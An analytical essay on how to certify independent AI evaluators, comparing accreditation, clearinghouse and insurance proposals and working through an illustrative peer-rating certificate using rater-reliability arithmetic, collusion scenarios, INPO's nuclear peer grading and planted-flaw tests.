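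Accreditation under international standards is the most established way to vouch for AI evaluators. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against it. A national accreditation body examines such a firm's procedures and the competence of its staff, and watches its auditors at work. This is a serious check, but only of the firm's ability to audit management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a developer has a system for managing AI risks, but it does not show that a particular model is safe.

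The older standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, is closer to the work of METR or SecureBio. It calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can, often by testing identical samples. AI evaluators could similarly compare results from testing the same model. But they still disagree about how to test for deception, whereas a laboratory measuring lead in water has an agreed method and a known right answer.

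Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal covers more of the problem. It includes accreditation, an "auditor of auditors", and four assurance levels for audits, from a time-limited look at one system to continuous checking meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels grade the audit rather than the auditor, which is useful because even an excellent evaluator can learn little in a week without access. The auditor of auditors would inspect finished work, whereas accreditation mostly shows what a firm could do when it applied. The PCAOB's record gives some reason to think such inspections improve audits.

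The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and pay them with fees collected from the industry. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors. This is the only one of the proposals that directly removes the pressure on auditors to please a developer so that they are invited back. It also resembles part of the Gujarat reform.

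The scheme is weak because the industry fee would be voluntary. A careful developer with little to hide would lose nothing by joining, but one that expected bad results could stay out and hire its own auditor. The scheme would work much better if a law like the one in Illinois accepted only audits that came through the clearinghouse.

The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors should do the technical work, with an agency overseeing them. But a president with influence over the clearinghouse could also affect which auditors it accredits and where it sends them.

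Another approach is insurance. An insurer that has to pay when an AI system causes harm loses money if the evaluation is wrong, so it has good reason to find out how risky the system is and to avoid evaluators who miss problems. A version of this is already on sale for AI agents. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests, which AIUC's standard requires every quarter.

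But an insurer only cares about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose the limit is $50 million, and a flaw has a 2 percent chance of causing damage. If the damage would be $50 million, the flaw costs the insurer $1 million on average, so it will pay for a careful evaluation. If the damage would be $10 billion, the flaw costs society $200 million on average but still costs the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer has just 0.5 percent of society's financial interest in finding it. Insurers also learn from claims, and they will have plenty about chatbots that give customers wrong information but hopefully none about disasters. Their money is therefore a good incentive for accurate work on common, moderate harms but a poor one for work on the dangers that worry most frontier evaluators.

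| Proposal | Who judges the evaluator | What the judgement rests on | Who chooses the evaluator for a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office scoring | A score on the AI Office's criteria | Expertise, skills and ties to the developer | The developer |
| ISO accreditation | A national accreditation body | Procedures, staff and observed audits | The developer |
| Brundage and colleagues | An accreditor and an "auditor of auditors" | Entry standards and inspection of work | The developer, on standard terms |
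| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | Minimum benchmarks and standards | The clearinghouse |
| Insurance | The insurer | Expected and actual losses | The insurer or its customer |

### Whether anyone asks the colleagues

None of these proposals relies on colleagues' confidential ratings. The closest existing practice is the AICPA's peer review, which also covers accounting firms that might sell the joint product with AIUC. But its reviewers look at the firms' ordinary work and would not necessarily know whether a test of an AI agent was any good. National accreditation bodies also send teams to assess one another so that countries can accept each other's certificates, but those teams formally inspect institutions rather than give private opinions about people.

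Evaluators are surely rated informally, because a developer will ask around before letting outsiders read its internal messages, and so will a donor before giving a few million dollars. The people they ask may know which evaluator runs careless tests or softened a finding under pressure. But nobody records these conversations, checks whether the speaker has a grudge, or gives the evaluator a chance to answer. The public never learns what the developer heard, and an evaluator with few friends in the field may lose work without knowing why.

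A formal scheme could correct some of that, but it would have to recruit raters from the same small group. Dattani, for instance, could hardly rate METR or Transluce. The certifier might have very few qualified raters left if it excluded everyone who had worked for the candidate, shared a major funder with it or hoped to be hired by it, but without any exclusions it would be collecting the opinions of friends and rivals. It would have to map these ties before choosing raters, so charts like Bak-Coleman's are useful even to those who reject his conclusions.

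## A peer certificate for AI evaluators worked through with numbers

Developers and donors already ask around about evaluators in private. A certifier could do the same under fixed rules about whom it asks and how it uses the answers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Every figure for the certificate is therefore invented for illustration unless it comes from a named study.

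### The rules of the scheme

Suppose 40 people at 20 organisations lead tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks. A non-profit certifier offers them a certificate on these terms:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who rates the candidate? | Eleven people who have worked with her or studied her tests in the past three years |
| Who picks the raters? | The certifier, by lottery from a list it compiles itself; the candidate can object to two names |
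| What do raters see? | Nothing new; they rate what they already know, but must say which of her tests they know and how |
| What do they give? | A score from 1 to 5 with written reasons; she needs an average of at least 3.5 |
| What does the public see? | Her name, the type of testing, the expiry date, the number of raters and the response rate |
| How does she lose the certificate? | It expires after three years; the certifier can withdraw it earlier for false reports, hidden conflicts of interest or seriously deficient work, and she can appeal to a panel that includes outsiders |

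This is a confidential reputation rating, the kind of peer certificate that takes the least work. If each rating takes an hour, certifying everyone takes 440 hours. The rules fix some weaknesses of Martindale-Hubbell's system, since the candidate does not nominate her raters and the public can see how many people ignored the survey.

The certifier keeps the scores secret, so developers cannot tell an excellent evaluator from an adequate one. They lose little as a result, because reviewers at machine-learning conferences agreed least about which papers were best. Secrecy also keeps candidates from advertising a score of 4.8 and pressing their colleagues to raise it to 4.9.

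The certificate covers only one type of testing. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same limit for organisations, so that a firm qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically qualify to test for hacking ability. They also describe California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026 and lets organisations earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The state could accept staff certificates as part of the evidence of expertise.

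### How many independent raters remain

Nobody has measured how well AI evaluators agree about one another. If they agree as well as Ramsey's doctors did, a single rating has a reliability of 0.175, and 11 raters together reach 0.70. Suppose the certifier has to remove four of them for conflicts of interest. One used to work for the candidate, another has applied for a job at her organisation, and two depend on her main donor. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the remaining seven have a combined reliability of (7 × 0.175) / (1 + 6 × 0.175), or 0.60.

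The certifier could draw four replacements only if enough other people knew the candidate's work.

Raters from one organisation are also worth less than their number suggests. Suppose four of the 11 work together and the candidate once gave a poor talk at their office. All four may mark her down for that talk, so their mistakes are not independent. If k raters share a fraction s of their error, they are worth only this many independent raters:

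k / (1 + (k − 1)·s)

Four colleagues who share half of their error are therefore worth 4 / 2.5, or 1.6 independent raters. A plain average of all 11 scores has a reliability of about 0.60, which is no better than leaving the four colleagues out. This is because the average counts their shared mistake four times. If the certifier first averages the colleagues' four scores and counts the result as one rating, reliability rises to 0.64.

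Taking only one rater from each organisation avoids the problem, but then every certificate needs raters from 11 of the 19 other organisations. Many of them may have nobody who knows the candidate's work.

### How many unfit evaluators would pass

Suppose 4 of the 40 evaluators are unfit, either incompetent or dishonest, and 95 percent of the 36 fit ones pass. The certificate's value then depends on how many unfit evaluators also pass.

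| Expected results (illustrative) | 60% of unfit evaluators pass | 20% of unfit evaluators pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit evaluators with a certificate | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Unfit evaluators with a certificate | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Unfit share of certificate holders | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Fit share of those who fail | 53% | 36% |

Without a certificate, a developer who picked an evaluator at random would have a 10 percent chance of getting an unfit one. A scheme that passes 60 percent of unfit applicants lowers that chance only to 6.6 percent. More than half of the people it rejects are fit, so a failed application would be weak evidence that an applicant is unfit.

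But developers don't pick evaluators at random. If some prefer lenient ones, and each unfit certificate holder gets three times as much work as a fit one, unfit evaluators do 17 percent of the certified work in the 60 percent case and 6.6 percent in the 20 percent case.

The 60 percent figure is not especially pessimistic. Suppose fitness follows a bell curve, the raters' shared opinion is exactly right, and the certifier sets the pass mark so that 95 percent of fit candidates pass. Random error alone would then allow about 37 percent of unfit candidates to pass when reliability is 0.70, and 47 percent when it is 0.60. Lenient ratings and favours would raise these figures. Reducing the share to 20 percent by adding raters would require about 25 raters per candidate, which is more than the number of organisations in the field.

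### Favours and the lone dissenter

Suppose all 11 raters think a candidate deserves a 3, a failing score. Three of them have agreed to help her, so they give her a 5 instead. Her average rises to (8 × 3 + 3 × 5) / 11, or 3.55, and she passes.

The certifier can prevent this by dropping the three highest and three lowest scores before averaging. Five 3s remain, so she gets a 3 and fails. With five colluders this no longer works, because two of the 5s remain and the average is 3.8. If conflicts of interest have reduced the panel to seven, dropping six scores would leave only one, so the certifier would have to drop fewer and could tolerate fewer colluders.

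The same rule can discard the most important score. Suppose ten raters give another candidate a 4, and the eleventh gives her a 1 because he knows she reported a test she never ran. After the certifier drops the extreme scores, her score is 4. If the certifier averaged all eleven scores instead, she would get 3.73 and still pass.

The certifier should use the scores only for competence and handle allegations about integrity separately, because one rater with proof that a candidate falsified a report should outweigh ten who have heard nothing, and averaging would prevent that. It could ask every rater whether they have direct knowledge that the candidate invented, altered or left out a result, or hid a conflict of interest. Any "yes" would go to an investigator, who would ask for evidence, compare the report with the computer logs and hear the candidate's side. The appeal panel could then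 review the file in confidence.

People outside the panel of raters should also be able to use the channel. The person most likely to know that a candidate invented a result is a junior colleague or an engineer at the developer, and neither would be a suitable judge of the candidate's general competence.

California has already passed a law requiring the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and let people use it to report misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The responsible agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. The official summary mentions fees and disclosures but no test of competence, so registration would not replace a certificate.

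The law also forbids registered auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. The remaining rule still covers the kind of job talks Bak-Coleman criticised at METR, at least where the work counts as an audit under the law.

### PeerBench and the reward for agreeing

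A certifier could give more weight to raters with a good record instead of dropping extreme scores. PeerBench, a prototype platform for testing AI models, does this with its test reviewers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed the platform because public tests leak into the data developers use to train models. Contributors write secret tests, and at least three randomly assigned reviewers score the quality of each test from −1 to 2. Tests with higher scores count for more in a model's final result.

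A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between her scores and the final consensus. Reviewers with a higher reputation count more toward that consensus, so a majority that makes the same mistake can keep increasing its own influence.

Suppose the consensus scores for four tests are 2, 1, 1 and 0. A reviewer who gives these same scores has a correlation of 1 with the consensus. Another reviewer agrees about the last three tests but gives the first a −1 because she noticed that its answer key is wrong. Her correlation is −0.43, although she is right about all four. The effect of this one disagreement would shrink as she reviewed more tests, but a reviewer who often found faults that others missed would continue to have a lower correlation.

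Reviewers can also see the other reviews of the same test, which makes it easy to copy the majority. In the full version of the scheme, participants would put down a deposit that they could lose for "systematic deviation from consensus". This gives raters the same bad incentive as simple payments for agreement. It also doesn't discourage leniency, since a reviewer who scores every test one point above the consensus still correlates perfectly with it.

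Weighting raters by reliability gives people who are both raters and candidates another way to influence their own results. Suppose Ann rates Bea, and both of them rate Carla. Bea can choose a score for Carla that makes Ann look unreliable, which reduces Ann's influence on Bea's result. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (2021) identifies this problem and proposes assigning raters so that it cannot arise. In a field of 40 people, such a rule would further shrink an already short list of raters.

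A certifier could avoid the circularity by weighting raters by how well their ratings match back-checks instead of the consensus. But if each rater has rated 11 of the 40 evaluators and the certifier back-checks eight evaluators a year, it would check only about two of each rater's judgements that year, far too few to show who is a good judge. Until the certifier had many years of data, it would do better to give all raters equal weight.

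Other parts of PeerBench are more useful for a certifier. Contributors must register a cryptographic fingerprint of each test before anyone sees it, so they cannot change it unnoticed later. The platform regularly retires tests and then publishes them with the models' answers and the reviews, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Wohnig and colleagues don't claim to have solved the incentive problems and ask for more research.

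### What could go wrong over several years

A scheme that worked in its first year could get worse as people learned what the certificate was worth. The certifier would need to watch for several problems.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Scores rise but back-check results don't improve | Have raters score the same sample files every year and adjust the pass mark | Extra work for raters; some candidates fail with scores that used to pass |
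| Collusion | Two or more people rate each other well above what others give them | Assign raters by lottery and drop extreme scores | The certifier also discards honest outliers |
| Silence | After a failed back-check, raters admit they already had doubts | Ask every rater about specific acts and tell those who report what happened | More allegations to investigate, some of them unfounded |
| Attacks on rivals | A rater is harsher than others on direct competitors but not on anyone else | Allow one competitor per panel and drop extreme scores | Fewer critics who know the work well |
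| Exclusion of newcomers and critics | They fail more often than their test results justify | Let candidates qualify through tests alone | The certifier has to build and pay for the tests |
| Shared blind spots | Outsiders find serious faults in work that every rater praised | Add raters from other fields and test for unfamiliar flaws | Outsiders need more time and make mistakes of their own |

Sample files can show whether raters' standards have slipped. If the average score for the same files rises from 3.0 to 3.4 over five years, the certifier can raise the pass mark by 0.4. But raters may stay strict with the files while becoming more lenient with people they know. If scores for colleagues rise while scores for the files stay the same, back-checks are needed to tell whether the candidates have improved or raters are favoring people they know.

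Silence is harder to notice because a panel that is hiding something looks like one with nothing to report. But when a back-check exposes a false report, the certifier can ask the candidate's raters in confidence whether they had suspected anything. If four of 11 had but didn't say so, the allegation channel isn't working.

Competitors' low scores can do as much harm as friends' high ones. Suppose a candidate deserves a 4 from everyone, but three competitors each give her a 1. Her average falls to 3.18 and she fails, unless the certifier drops the extreme scores, which restores her average to 4. Banning all competitors from reviewing would be simpler but might exclude the best-informed critics, as with American audit firms.

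A newcomer's problem is that few people know her work. If only three colleagues can rate her, reliability is 0.39, and her result depends mostly on which three they are. The certifier could refuse to rate her until more people know her work, but then she might never get the jobs that would make it known.

Critics of the industry may find it even harder. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer could cite the lack of a certificate as a respectable reason to turn away a critic whom established evaluators dislike. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors" for good-faith research on AI safety. A certifier cannot grant these, but it can disregard a developer's complaint against a candidate unless it comes with evidence.

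Dropping scores and rearranging panels would not correct mistakes that all the raters share. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and developers' staff have close social ties and "similar schools of thought" about AI risks. If everyone in the field trusts a test for deception that doesn't work, a candidate who runs it skilfully will still get excellent scores from all 11 raters.

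### INPO's confidential grades for nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry has run a confidential peer-grading scheme for more than four decades through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO explains its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. Because INPO is describing itself, its account of the procedure is more useful than its praise for the results.

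An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, and INPO grades the plant's performance from 1 to 5. Full peer reviews have typically used 18 to 25 experts, who inspect the plant's work and watch its operators handle simulated emergencies. These reviews are far more demanding than an hour-long survey. INPO has a budget of about $110 million and around 375 staff, and it expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

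INPO gives its findings to the utility's chief executive, and members may not pass the reports on or use them to gain a competitive advantage. But the utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also receives the reports. INPO says its results affect members' insurance rates, so a poor evaluation can cost a utility money even though the public never hears of it. If a utility ignores INPO's demands, INPO can go to the utility's board and eventually suspend its membership.

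A certifier of AI evaluators could copy this arrangement by sending detailed scores to insurers and publishing only the certificate. Insurers would have better information than a pass or fail, and raters would not worry about the public working out who wrote what. But raters would soon learn that a low score raised a colleague's insurance costs, which would give them a new reason to be lenient.

In GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO officials defended secrecy by arguing that publicity would make plant staff less candid and lead utilities to become defensive and aim merely to satisfy the rules. These arguments are reasonable, but GAO also found that relying on INPO's private warnings kept safety information from the public. About 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the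 industry privately. One of these cases concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

An AI certifier might similarly learn that a widely used model had a dangerous flaw. It would need a rule for such cases, and INPO's is a good one. INPO first tells the utility to report any violation of federal regulations. If the utility does not, INPO becomes responsible for making sure the NRC finds out.

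Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the grades are accurate. INPO says far fewer plants now fall into its lower categories. It also reports fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems, so the plants have probably improved, though grade inflation is possible. Outsiders can't compare each plant's grade with its later record. A certifier could let a few independent researchers make that comparison in confidence.

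Despite their expertise, people across the industry missed the same problem. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel, where leaking boric acid had corroded the steel. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises an investigation that called the damage preventable. The plant's owner, the NRC and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. It is unclear how INPO had graded the plant. In 2003, after several leaks of this kind, INPO began special reviews of the parts at risk.

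INPO also has advantages that AI evaluators lack. Every utility knows that an accident at one plant could hurt the whole industry, so even competitors have a reason to be strict with one another. The NRC can take legal action if peer pressure fails. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for Britain's railways, says the commission that investigated the 2010 oil spill suggested a similar body for oil companies. But the commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight.

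### Checking the work instead of the reputation

In 1984, according to GAO, NRC inspectors examined how the Davis-Besse plant was managed but did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled its feedwater system. The NRC then switched to inspections that included the equipment. A certifier of AI evaluators could similarly examine candidates' tests instead of asking colleagues about them.

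Suppose the certifier picks three of the candidate's evaluations at random and has six experts read each one without seeing her name. Agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS suggests that six are enough for a reliability of about 0.70 on each evaluation. The certifier also repeats part of one evaluation without warning her, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. Finally, it gives her AI models with planted flaws and counts how many of them she finds.

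Suppose a fit evaluator finds each planted flaw 80 percent of the time and an unfit one finds it 40 percent of the time. Anyone who finds more than half of the flaws passes.

| Planted flaws | Needed to pass | Fit evaluators who pass | Unfit evaluators who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 32% |
| 10 | 6 | 97% | 17% |

A test with ten flaws would therefore do better than the 20 percent case, and it wouldn't require anyone's opinion. This assumes that the flaws are independent. If all ten involve the same trick, an evaluator who doesn't know it will miss them all, and the test will be hardly more informative than one with a single flaw. The comparison also assumes that unfit evaluators are unskilled, but a skilled, dishonest evaluator would find the flaws as easily as an honest one.

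Kalkar and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which forensic laboratories already use. They suggest hiding some of them in routine work, because an evaluator who knows a certifier is watching will probably work harder than usual. But to hide a test, the certifier would need a developer to hand over a doctored model as if it were a normal job. Some developers might refuse, and one that agreed could warn an evaluator it liked.

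The two versions differ greatly in cost:

| Illustrative comparison | Reputation ratings | Work review and repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of rating or review per candidate | 11 | 144, at 8 hours per reader and file |
| Other costs | Checking raters' ties | Computing time, planted flaws and the back-check |
| Unfit evaluators who pass | 60% | 20% |
| Unfit share of certificate holders | 6.6% | 2.3% |
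| A newcomer whom three colleagues know | Reliability of 0.39 | The same tests as everyone else |
| What raters need to know about the candidate | Her past work | Nothing |

If the 40 evaluators did the reviewing themselves, each would have to spend 48 hours a year on it, a little more than a working week. Over three years, the work-based version takes 5,320 more hours than the reputation ratings and keeps out 1.6 more unfit evaluators, or about 3,300 hours for each additional one kept out. That is too much time to spend keeping out someone who checks whether a shop's chatbot gives correct refund advice, but it seems like little time to spend keeping out someone whose clean report could help to release a model that can break into hospitals' computers.

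Reviewers would still need a standard to judge the files against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5 percent of the documents it covered referred to an established standard or certification. Without a standard, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether ten attempts at a task were enough. The certifier would have to write its own guide, with examples of good and bad work, and revise it as researchers learned more.

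Even a good guide can contain invalid methods. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish showing that an evaluator can apply a method properly from showing that the method supports her conclusion. Planted flaws help show the second only if they resemble real ones, and the certifier can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. Evaluators from outside the usual circle might find such flaws, which is a strong reason to let them qualify through tests even if no established colleague will vouch for them.

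The work-based version would also need the allegation channel. If a candidate completed 12 evaluations in three years and falsified one, a random sample of three evaluations would miss it three times out of four. The certifier would then be most likely to learn about it from a colleague who knew and was willing to report it.
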